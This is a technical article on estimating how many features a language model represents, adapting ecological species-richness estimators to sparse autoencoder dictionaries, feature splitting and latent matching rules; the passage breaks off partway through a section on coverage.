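# Estimating how many features a neural network represents from feature discovery curves

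## Features, dictionaries and the problem of unseen species

Much interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network by breaking its internal activity into parts that a person can describe. Researchers call these parts features and collect them in catalogues. When they build larger tools, they find more features, and nobody knows how many a large network has.

Ecologists can estimate how many species a forest survey missed from the pattern of those it found. Researchers could try the same methods on catalogues of features to estimate how many features are missing. No published study appears to have done so.

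### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The length of the list is the layer's dimension, and one can picture the list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

Most work on features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, and that the activation vector extends further in that direction when the property is more strongly present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The direction was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it.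 When the team set its activity to ten times the highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, by using directions that overlap a little. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, the layer could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest cases in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features can share a single dimension if one raises the value along it and the other lowers it. Reading the features from that value fails only when both are active and cancel out. If each is active on one token in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on one token in ten thousand.

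Three features fit into a plane in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only one is active, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers it exactly. When all three are equally active, they sum to zero, which is the same result as when none is active.

The arrangement works only for features that are seldom active together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same assumption, that any one text expresses a small fraction of the possible concepts, and finds that the number of features a layer can hold then grows exponentially with its dimension. A layer's size is therefore a poor guide to how many features it contains.

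### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the network they are studying. Its units are called latents, and together they form a dictionary. Many papers also call the latents "features", which blurs the difference between a unit of the SAE and a property that the studied network represents.

Each latent has a reading direction $e_i$, a threshold $b_i$ and a writing direction $d_i$. Given an activation $x$, the SAE first computes how strongly each latent fires:

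$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where $b$ is a fixed offset. Training adjusts all of these quantities to keep the following loss small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises each latent in proportion to how strongly it fires, which favours explanations that use few latents. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Some SAEs omit the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents on each token.

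Suppose an SAE reads and writes along the same three directions in the plane as before: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. It has no thresholds or offset, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. For the activation $(2, 0.2)$, the three latents read about 2, −0.83 and −1.17, so only the first fires after ReLU and the SAE returns $(2, 0)$. The squared error is 0.04 and the sparsity penalty is 1, for a loss of 1.04. Firing the first latent at about 2.12 and the second at about 0.23 would reconstruct the activation exactly, but the penalty alone would be about 1.17. The reconstruction with one latent therefore has the lower loss, and the SAE treats the remaining 0.2 as noise.

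If the third latent is removed and the third feature is active at strength 2, neither remaining latent fires and the squared error is 4. Restoring the missing latent would lower the loss by 3, to 1. Averaged over all tokens, that reduction is 0.03 if the feature is active on one token in a hundred, but only 0.000003 if it is active on one in a million. A dictionary with a limited number of latents therefore tends to cover common features and leave out rare ones.

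Researchers choose a dictionary's width, the number of latents, before training, and this limits how many features the dictionary can hold. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried widths from 512 to 131,072 on one layer of 512 neurons. The widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million latents.

Researchers call one of these latents dead if it never fires on a given sample of data and alive if it does, so the division depends on the sample. Templeton and colleagues checked 10 million tokens. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, checked 100,000 positions in each of 18 layers of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells, and counted 82,525 latents alive and 419 dead. A latent that fires once in a million positions would almost certainly count as alive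 on the larger sample and probably as dead on the smaller one. The division also depends on how the dictionary is trained. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match data that the dictionary was representing badly, which gave them more live latents at the same width.

### Why the length of the list matters

Bricken and colleagues wrote that a good decomposition would let researchers watch a network for a particular feature, show that the network was using a given property on a given example, or change its behaviour predictably. Templeton and colleagues reported latents for deception, security holes in code and biological weapons, and said they hoped interpretability could become a "test set for safety".

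A partial catalogue is enough for watching a feature it already lists. But someone who claims that a network has no feature for some dangerous skill, because the catalogue lists none, needs to know how much the catalogue leaves out.

In May 2024, the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet were still missing a great many of its features. The model could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. They wrote that they had no estimate of the total number of features and no way of knowing when they had found them all, and they doubted whether a total was "even the right frame". They thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". With the methods of the time, finding every feature in every layer would have taken much more computing power than training the model.

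Chris Olah, a co-author, returned to the subject that July in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of notes that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. A dictionary with 13 million features had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which would mean at least a hundred times more features, each correspondingly rarer in the data. He called these the possible "dark matter" of neural networks, since they could make up most of the features and be too rare for current methods to find. Better dictionaries would find more of them, but a large part might stay out of reach.

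The coffee-shop argument holds only if each thing the model can discuss has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues had already described an alternative, in which features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, with no feature for the city itself. To the extent that Claude handles coffee shops this way, it needs far fewer features than there are places it can talk about. Olah's factor of a hundred is best read as a reason to expect many missing features rather than as a measurement.

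The nearest thing to a figure from another laboratory came the same summer, when OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* said that fully mapping a frontier model's concepts might take "billions or trillions of features". This range spans a factor of a thousand and has no derivation, so it is a guess about how large a tool the mapping would need.

No laboratory appears to have published an estimate since. Shi and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, say the question "How many features does a model have?" must be restated before anyone can answer it, because the features a layer can represent, those a decoder can read back together and those a network can compute with are different counts, and none of them is the width of a dictionary. The large laboratories have also moved away from full decomposition as a goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced this change for Google DeepMind in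 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Lindsey (2026) announced it for Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. Catalogues continue to appear, including Kendiukhov's, but readers cannot tell from the number of latents in a catalogue how much is missing.

### What a survey of species can reveal about the ones it missed

In *Estimating species richness*, Gotelli and Colwell use a jar of jellybeans to explain the ecologist's problem. Each bean is an individual and each colour is a species. A few colours are common and most are rare. Someone takes a handful and tries to infer how many colours the jar holds, a total ecologists call richness. The handful nearly always contains fewer colours than the jar.

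Suppose we draw the beans one at a time and plot the number of colours found against the number of beans drawn. Ecologists call this an accumulation curve; for features, "discovery curve" is a plainer name. The curve rises fastest at the start and then flattens, because more and more draws repeat a colour already found.

Reading the total off the curve requires waiting for it to go flat, which can take impractically long. An inventory of ants in a Costa Rican rainforest was still gaining one or two species a year after nearly 30 years of collecting. A curve may look flat because few species are left to find, or because many are left and all of them are rare.

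How often each kind was found helps to tell these cases apart. Two handfuls of 20 beans, drawn from different jars, might each contain six colours. In the first handful the colours appear 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3 times. In the second, one colour appears 15 times and the other five once each. The first jar may well hold only those six colours, since a seventh that was about as common would probably have shown up. The second jar probably holds more, because five of its colours appeared only once and colours that rare are easily missed. Kinds found exactly once are called singletons and kinds found exactly twice are called doubletons, and the standard estimators of unseen species rely heavily on the number of each.

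The inference requires random sampling from a "closed" jar, one whose colours and their proportions stay the same throughout. Field data are seldom random samples of individuals. In one of Gotelli and Colwell's examples, 121 soil samples yielded 952 tree seedlings, and seedlings of the same species tended to come up in the same sample. Ecologists handle such clumping by treating the sample as the unit and recording only which species each one contains. They also restrict the estimate to a limited area, because when a survey spreads into new habitats the curve keeps climbing and there may be no plateau to estimate.

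### From species to latents

There are at least three ways to search for more features, and the terms of a species survey attach to each differently.

| | More text, one dictionary | Repeated training runs | Wider dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | A latent | A set of matching latents from different runs | A set of matching latents from different widths |
| Individual | One firing on one token | None; a run has a match or lacks one | None |
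| Sampling unit | A document | A training run | No true replicate |
| Survey effort | Tokens read | Number of runs | Number of latents, usually live ones |
| Singleton | A latent that fires once | A latent with no match in any other run | Undefined with one dictionary per width |

Reading more text with one dictionary is most like sampling from the jar, but the number of latents found can never exceed the dictionary's width. This method therefore estimates how many latents are alive, not how many features the network has. Repeated runs and wider dictionaries come closer to estimating the number of features. However, results from different widths are awkward to treat as survey data because each width is a different instrument, as if an ecologist had used a larger net on every visit.

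Networks suit the method better than forests do in one respect, because a trained network with frozen weights has a fixed set of features, if it has a definite set at all, whereas species enter and leave most natural communities. How often each feature is active still depends on the text. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries without any text in the dialogue format that people use with the model, which is like leaving a habitat out of a species survey.

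Latents match species much less well. A botanist who returns to a plot expects to find the same species, but retraining an SAE from a different random starting point can produce different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable across such runs when 64 could fire at once, about 56% when 128 could, and almost none when 256 could. At the last setting, nearly every latent would be a singleton, and an estimator would return an enormous number of unseen kinds because of how the SAE was configured. Wider dictionaries also cause feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general latent, so the count rises although the network has not changed.

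It is also unclear whether latents are the right thing to count. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers, the blocks between its attention steps, give as sparse a description as SAE latents do. The network's design fixes the number of neurons, so counting neurons would leave no unseen kinds to estimate. Richness is also well defined only if there are separate kinds to count. Olah raised the possibility in the same Anthropic notes that some features are continuous, like a position in the week that can fall between Tuesday and Wednesday. Counting each direction within such a feature would give an infinite total. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

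SAE latents also differ from beans drawn from a jar in two ways that affect the statistics. First, they are not independent draws, because an SAE trains all its latents together and a latent adds little if it covers what another already covers. Second, a latent may correspond to nothing in the network. Spurious latents that fail to recur are counted as singletons, and the estimators are most sensitive to the number of singletons.

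These difficulties set the order of work for anyone attempting an estimate:

1. Choose the unit, which may be a single latent or a group of related ones, and fix the matching rule that decides when two finds are the same.
2. Choose an estimator that suits the data. Counts of firings and records of presence across runs call for different versions.
3. Record the discovery curve, together with the measure of effort, the text sample and the test for dead latents.
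4. Check for false finds, for instance by running the whole procedure on artificial data with a known number of features.
5. Look for an upper limit from some other source, such as the geometry of the layer, because the survey itself mainly supports a lower one.
6. Word the claim so that it names the layer, the text and the unit, and keeps the share of features found apart from the share of feature occurrences that the found ones account for.

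## Choosing what to count and when two finds are the same feature

Anyone counting features must first choose what kind of thing to count, and then decide when two finds are the same feature. Both choices affect the total, just as two botanists who disagree about whether a group of similar orchids is one species or five will report different totals from the same field.

The choice of what to count is far from settled. Shi and colleagues assessed fifty open questions about superposition and had to reformulate only three, including how many features a model has. Their reformulation requires a list of candidate features, a type of decoder and an error tolerance to be specified before features can be counted. They found no report of a count that specified all three for a trained network.

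### One layer, several totals

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a network represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a wider SAE might learn nine, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square".

Suppose also that the layer has four neurons, that the three colours point 120 degrees apart in one plane, and that the three shapes do the same in another. The total now depends on the unit:

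| Unit | Total | What the total depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | 6 or 9 | The dictionary's width and sparsity setting |
| Concept a person can name | 6, 9 or 15 | Whether the list has "blue", "blue square" or both |
| Direction the network uses | 6, or 3 if later layers read only colour | Experiments on what later layers read |
| Subspace | 2 | How the researcher groups directions |
| Neuron | 4 | The network's design |

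Safety claims usually concern nameable concepts, such as biological weapons. But people can always name finer concepts, and the network may not have a separate part for each one. Directions that the network uses are closer to what most researchers mean by a feature, but confirming that the network uses a direction takes an experiment, and testing millions of them is slow. In practice, researchers count latents because a dictionary already lists them.

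### Feature splitting

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two in its place, and the largest had eleven that were more specific. Counting latents therefore gives one, two or eleven for the same city, depending on the dictionary, or fourteen if the three dictionaries are pooled without merging.

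Merging every descendant back into "San Francisco" gives a stable count of one but discards any finer distinctions the network makes. Wider dictionaries also add latents that don't come from splitting existing ones. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest. A discovery curve should rise for the earthquake latents, but whether it should rise for the extra San Francisco latents depends on what is being counted.

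When a feature splits, it would help to know whether the split matches a distinction in the network. The split alone doesn't show this, because the training objective can favour splitting even when the data contain no finer distinction.

In a related fault called absorption, the general latent still exists but fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover. Shi and colleagues describe an example from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in which a latent for words beginning with S does not fire on "short", and a more specific latent for that word carries the first-letter information instead. A count by name would list "begins with S" as found, but a count based on when latents fire would show that this one misses some S words.

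### Whether any width gives the right units

If some dictionary width gave the network's own units, the only problem would be choosing the right width. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into others. By moving latents between dictionaries of different widths, they found that the narrower ones were incomplete. They then asked whether the latents of a wide dictionary were atomic.

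Because of the sparsity penalty, an SAE with spare latents can lower its loss by storing combinations of features. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions, each active at strength 1. Two separate latents reconstruct the blue square with a penalty of $2\lambda$. One latent along the diagonal between them reconstructs it just as well but fires at about 1.41, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

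Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, which rebuilds the writing directions of another SAE's latents instead of a network's activations. They applied a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to a dictionary of 49,152 latents for the language model GPT-2 small. About four meta-latents were active for each original latent. The latent for Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby broke down into sports, Ireland and words starting with R, among others.

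The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the writing directions. To test the meta-latents' descriptions, the researchers showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions for one latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which suggests that the wide dictionary partly recombined what a narrow one already contained.

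The figure of 2,304 shouldn't be read as the true number of units, because the researchers also chose that width and almost half of the variance remained unexplained. Shi and colleagues add that the meta-SAE reconstructs a dictionary's weights, and that nobody tested whether GPT-2 itself treats Einstein as a combination. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only two small models and no very large dictionaries. They remain uncertain whether canonical units exist and advise choosing a width to suit the task. That advice works for someone looking for useful latents, but it doesn't define a total number of features to estimate.

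### The theory of atomic features

A reply came in October 2026. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is one underlying set of units and that dictionaries recover more of it as they grow. They start by assuming that each activation is a sum

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th atom, $z_i(x)$ is its strength on input $x$, and at most $K$ of the $M$ atoms are active at once. The directions must also overlap little enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the sum.

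If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs and their strengths vary freely, this description is essentially unique. No other dictionary of the same kind can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ latents at a time. A dictionary with fewer latents in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once.

The dispute over whether the coloured shapes have six features or nine depends partly on whether a network's features can vary in strength. If blue and square are always fully on or fully off, a "blue square" latent reproduces every blue square exactly, and the nine-latent dictionary is a good description. But if blue can be weak while square is strong, that latent can't reproduce the combination, because it scales both together.

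Real dictionaries are smaller than $M$ and only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of those shares over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common. A dictionary of $m$ latents then recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The dictionary must allow $K$ latents at once and come close to the lowest possible loss, and any two atoms must sometimes occur apart. A separate theorem covers hierarchies, where "dog" never occurs without "pet".

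The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common atom is proportional to $1/i^2$, the guarantee covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, which is only about 360 when $m$ is 131,072. If frequencies fall as $1/i$ (Zipf's law), which Templeton and colleagues suggested might be roughly true of concepts, it covers very few atoms until $m$ is close to $M$. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, dictionaries recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

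They tested three predictions from the theory with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

- **Latents in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones.** Of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in every larger dictionary.
- **Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents.** Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets. For principal components, the directions along which data vary most, the share was at most 15%.
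- **Large enough dictionaries should hold both general and specific features.** In hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species, average recovery at every level was best in one of the two widest dictionaries.

The third result suggests that too tight a limit on simultaneous latents is a likelier cause of splitting than dictionary width. In the 512-latent dictionary, a latent for words beginning with "a" fired on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, its nearest equivalent fired on 24% of them, because more specific latents fired instead. The 131,072-latent dictionary again had a general "a" latent, which fired on 95%. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest, the dip disappeared.

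Peng and colleagues call a latent that mixes several atoms a molecule, and they suggest that Anthropic's latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are molecules that share a regional atom. If all eleven San Francisco latents mix the city with something more specific, a better dictionary would replace them with twelve latents, one for the city and eleven for the specifics.

This may also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents, while the number active on a token stayed between about 42 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised their limit on active latents per token from 32 to 128 over the range they tested. Under the atomic theory, the GPT-2 dictionaries may have had too few active latents per token to separate the atoms. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment with a looser limit would test this.

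The theory makes a total meaningful but does not give its value, since $M$ remains unknown. Roughly 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries did not persist. The tests also do not yet cover the internal layers of a language model, where most feature catalogues come from.

### Features that take up more than one dimension

Counting directions assumes that each feature is a direction. Days of the week are a well-known apparent exception. Shi and colleagues describe work by Engels and colleagues in which the days lie around a circle in a plane of the network's activation space, as the months do. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying only the activations in that plane from one prompt into another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer.

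A dictionary can cover such a circle with many latents, each responding to a short arc. The number it needs depends on the precision required. Ten latents are enough if every point on the circle must lie within about 18 degrees of a latent, but a limit of 8 degrees requires 23.

In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues studied how five kinds of dictionary represent curved features in Llama 3.1 8B. The dictionaries explained more of each curved feature as the researchers allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the feature occupied. In principle, a small group of latents could span a curved feature, since two latents with adjustable strengths can account for a plane. Most of the latents responded to a limited stretch of the curve. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents for the final digit and others for the decade.

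Counting whole subspaces would avoid this inflation, but it requires deciding which latents belong together. Statistics on which latents fire together separated colours, days and temperatures, while grouping latents by similar directions did not.

The circles may also be made of ordinary features. In a competing account that Shi and colleagues cite, compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, one for each month, produces a similar circle. Peng and colleagues also argue that correlations in when features are active are enough to produce curved structure. The months would count as twelve features on this account, but as one if the circle is itself a single feature, and we can't tell which is correct from the circle's shape.

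### Neurons as the unit

In October and November 2026, several researchers argued for returning to neurons as units of analysis, which interpretability researchers had largely abandoned. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units, called poles. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

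In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron appears to have two functions if judged only by its inputs, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

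Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each, or about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles. With one job for each of 90% of the poles and two for each of another 7%, the total is about 3.4 million jobs, plus those of the remaining 3%. OpenAI's "billions or trillions" referred to a much larger model, but even one billion is about 300 times as many.

A second advantage of counting neurons is that retraining a dictionary cannot change them. Cammarata trained image models across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that where a small model had a single car neuron, a larger one had several neurons for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, except that the networks themselves differ, not just the dictionaries.

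The number of jobs is less certain than the number of neurons. Cammarata says his percentages depend on what counts as "one thing", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, sorts what each neuron does into modes and describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A survey of too little text would miss that mode. Counting modes therefore runs into the unseen species problem again within each neuron, even though the list of neurons is complete from the start.

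A network can also represent more than a full list of its neurons would show. Shone and Dunlap found that facts usually depend on many neurons, each with a related meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. If the meaning lies in such combinations, a few million neurons could express far more than a few million concepts.

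The latents in a dictionary also don't simply correspond to individual neurons. Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of latents with every neuron in the earlier layers, and 82% of the latents had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. They also found neurons much harder to interpret than latents, in a 2024 model and with the tools of the time, though the newer results weaken that finding. The low correlations still suggest that latents and neurons divide the network up differently.

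Neurons are the better unit for a complete inventory of a network's parts, but one would still have to examine combinations of neurons to find out whether the network represents a particular concept.

### Deciding that two latents match

Counting latents across several dictionaries requires a rule for deciding when two latents match. Most studies compare writing directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Peng and colleagues use a threshold of 0.7, which allows angles of up to about 46 degrees. Leask and colleagues use 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma, after exploring the data.

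Two latents with a cosine similarity of 0.7 may represent related concepts rather than the same feature, because related concepts also point in similar directions. Chance is a smaller concern at this level, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 small's layers, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The similarities form a continuous spread with no obvious threshold, and the choice of threshold greatly changes the count. Peng and colleagues compared how strongly latents fired in two embedding models and found 11,000 shared features at a correlation of 0.7 and 27,000 at 0.5.

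The rule must also specify how many partners a latent may have. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 latents in the wider dictionary had no close counterpart in the narrower one, and the other 879 did. If several latents may share a partner, the two dictionaries together contain $768 + 657 = 1{,}425$ features. If each latent may have only one partner, at most 768 pairs can form, and the total is at least 1,536. The stricter rule counts the extra latents produced when one latent splits as new features, while the looser rule leaves them out, along with any extra latents that really are new.

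Two latents can write in the same direction but fire on different tokens, as happens when absorption leaves a gap in one of them. Correlating their activity over the same text can reveal this. In the persistence test by Peng and colleagues, judging matches by activity instead of direction lowered the share of latents that matched from 72.6% to 59.7% in one model and from 69.4% to 66.4% in the other. The result also depends on the text, since latents that differ only on rare inputs will look identical in a sample without those inputs.

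The most demanding test is whether two latents have the same effect on the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) applied this test to two image models. Li paired the latents of separately trained SAEs one to one by direction. Li then removed a latent's contribution in one run and its partner's in another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary width. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners. Some pairs failed because one-to-one pairing gives every latent a partner even when none is suitable.

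Running the whole model for each pair is expensive, so Li also derived a cheaper measure from the layer where the SAE sits. The error of a match there is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two writing directions, $\rho$ measures how well the latents' firing agrees across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. With equal strengths and both cosines at 0.95, the error is about 0.2 and the pair passes. With a direction cosine of 0.7, the error cannot fall below 0.51, even if the latents fire on exactly the same tokens. This measure predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of images. So latents that only just meet the usual threshold of 0.7 are poor substitutes for each other, at least in these image models.

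### Matches that form a chain

Even a fixed threshold does not determine the total number of features, because matching is not transitive. For example, latents A, B and C from three dictionaries might point at 0, 35 and 70 degrees in a plane. The cosine is 0.82 between A and B and between B and C, but 0.34 between A and C. At a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C.

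Suppose a researcher goes through the latents in turn, comparing each with the first member of every existing group. If the order is A, B, C, then B joins A and C starts its own group, which gives two features, one doubleton and one singleton. If the order is B, A, C, then A and C both join B, which gives one feature and no singletons or doubletons. Estimators of unseen species depend on the singleton and doubleton counts, so the order of the latents could change the estimate.

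There are two common ways to remove the dependence on order. One is to group all finds connected by a chain of matches, as Leask and colleagues do when they swap groups of latents between dictionaries. This always puts A, B and C together. The other is to require all members of a group to match one another. This always leaves at least two groups here, but B could go with either A or C. Peng and colleagues also report a cautious version of one-to-one matching that accepts a pair only if neither latent has any other match. This may undercount the features that two dictionaries share because it discards ambiguous cases.

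Ten latents spaced evenly around a circle are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.81. At a threshold of 0.7, linking chains of similar latents merges all ten into one feature. Going through the latents in turn, and counting each only if it is not too similar to one already counted, gives four or five features, depending on the order. At a threshold of 0.9, all ten stay separate. A single group is arguably correct if the latents represent one circular feature, but badly wrong if they represent ten related but distinct concepts.

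Anyone making an estimate should fix both the threshold and the grouping procedure before counting singletons, then repeat the count under a stricter and a looser rule. If the total changes several-fold between the two, it depends more on the rule than on the network.

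## Estimators for unseen species and the lower bound they give

Once researchers have fixed a matching rule, they can summarize a survey by counting how many features turned up once, how many turned up twice, and so on. Ecologists have several formulas for estimating the number of unseen species from such counts. The formulas give different totals because they are based on different assumptions about the unseen species.

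### Counts of individuals and records of presence

Abundance data record how many individuals of each species a survey caught. The notation $f_k$ usually means the number of species with exactly $k$ individuals caught, so $f_1$ is the number of singletons, $f_2$ the number of doubletons, and $f_0$ the unknown number of species the survey missed.

Incidence data record only whether each species was present in each of $T$ sampling units, such as traps or plots. $Q_k$ is the number of species present in exactly $k$ units. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes the usual model, in which the units are independent and species $i$ has a fixed chance $\pi_i$ of appearing in any one unit, which can differ between species. Ecologists often prefer incidence data for clonal plants and other organisms whose individuals are hard to count. Repeated training runs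 also produce incidence data.

Suppose a researcher trains $T = 10$ SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. Each SAE has 12,000 latents, and each of its latents matches a different feature, so the runs contain $U = 120{,}000$ occurrences of features in total. Together the runs contain $S_{obs} = 20{,}000$ distinct features, of which $Q_1 = 3{,}000$ appear in exactly one run and $Q_2 = 1{,}000$ appear in exactly two. These numbers are invented, and for now every latent counts as a real feature.

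### Estimating the total from two surveys

The oldest method, now called Lincoln-Petersen, needs only two surveys. Suppose two of the runs, A and B, share 9,000 features. Run A then contains 75% of the features in run B. If it also contains 75% of all features, the total is $12{,}000 / 0.75 = 16{,}000$. In general, for surveys that find $n_1$ and $n_2$ kinds and share $m$ of them,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

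*drpop* (2021) traces the approach to John Graunt in the 1600s and later to Laplace. It works only if finding a feature in one survey does not make it more likely to appear in the other.

The estimate of 16,000 must be too low, because the ten runs found 20,000 features. It is low because features that are easy to find tend to appear in both runs, so run A contains a larger share of run B's features than of all features. Choosing a different overlap would not help, because the other numbers in the example limit the average overlap between two runs to between about 7,960 and 10,020, so the estimate would still be between 14,400 and 18,100.

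One remedy is to group features that are about equally easy to find and apply the formula to each group. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) generalizes this by letting the chance of capture depend on any measured trait. Suppose each run finds 8,000 features that are often active, 7,800 of them shared, and 4,000 that are seldom active, 1,200 of them shared. The separate estimates are about 8,200 and 13,300, for a total of 21,500. If some features within a group are still easier to find than others in both runs, this total will also be too low.

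Horvitz-Thompson weighting takes the idea further by giving each find its own weight. If a feature had a one-in-four chance of turning up anywhere in the survey, then for each such feature found there are on average three more like it that the survey missed, so the find counts as four. With $P_i$ as the chance of finding feature $i$ at least once,

$$\hat{N} = \sum_{i\ \text{found}} \frac{1}{P_i}$$

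If a run finds feature $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, ten independent runs find it at least once with probability $P_i = 1 - (1 - \pi_i)^{10}$. The estimator counts each feature found as $1/P_i$ features. That is almost exactly one for a feature with a 50% chance per run, about 1.5 for a 10% chance, and about 10.5 for a 1% chance.

Nobody knows the chances. Estimating each feature's chance as the share of runs in which it appeared gives a total of about 21,800. This method overstates the chances of singletons, many of which are rarer features that happened to turn up. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* (2023) describes the usual parametric solution. Researchers assume that the chances follow a particular distribution, fit it to the counts, and divide the number of species found by the fitted chance of finding a species. The estimate depends on the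 distribution they choose.

### Coverage and the next run

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to estimate the chance that the next observation will be something new, and their reasoning also applies to training runs. If the researcher adds an eleventh run, the features new to the catalogue will be those that appear only in that run. The order of the runs doesn't matter, so on average each run contributes an equal share of the singletons. The eleventh should therefore add about $Q_1 / T = 300$ new features.

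The other 11,700 features in that run would already be in the catalogue. This share is the coverage, the proportion of all occurrences that belong to kinds already found:

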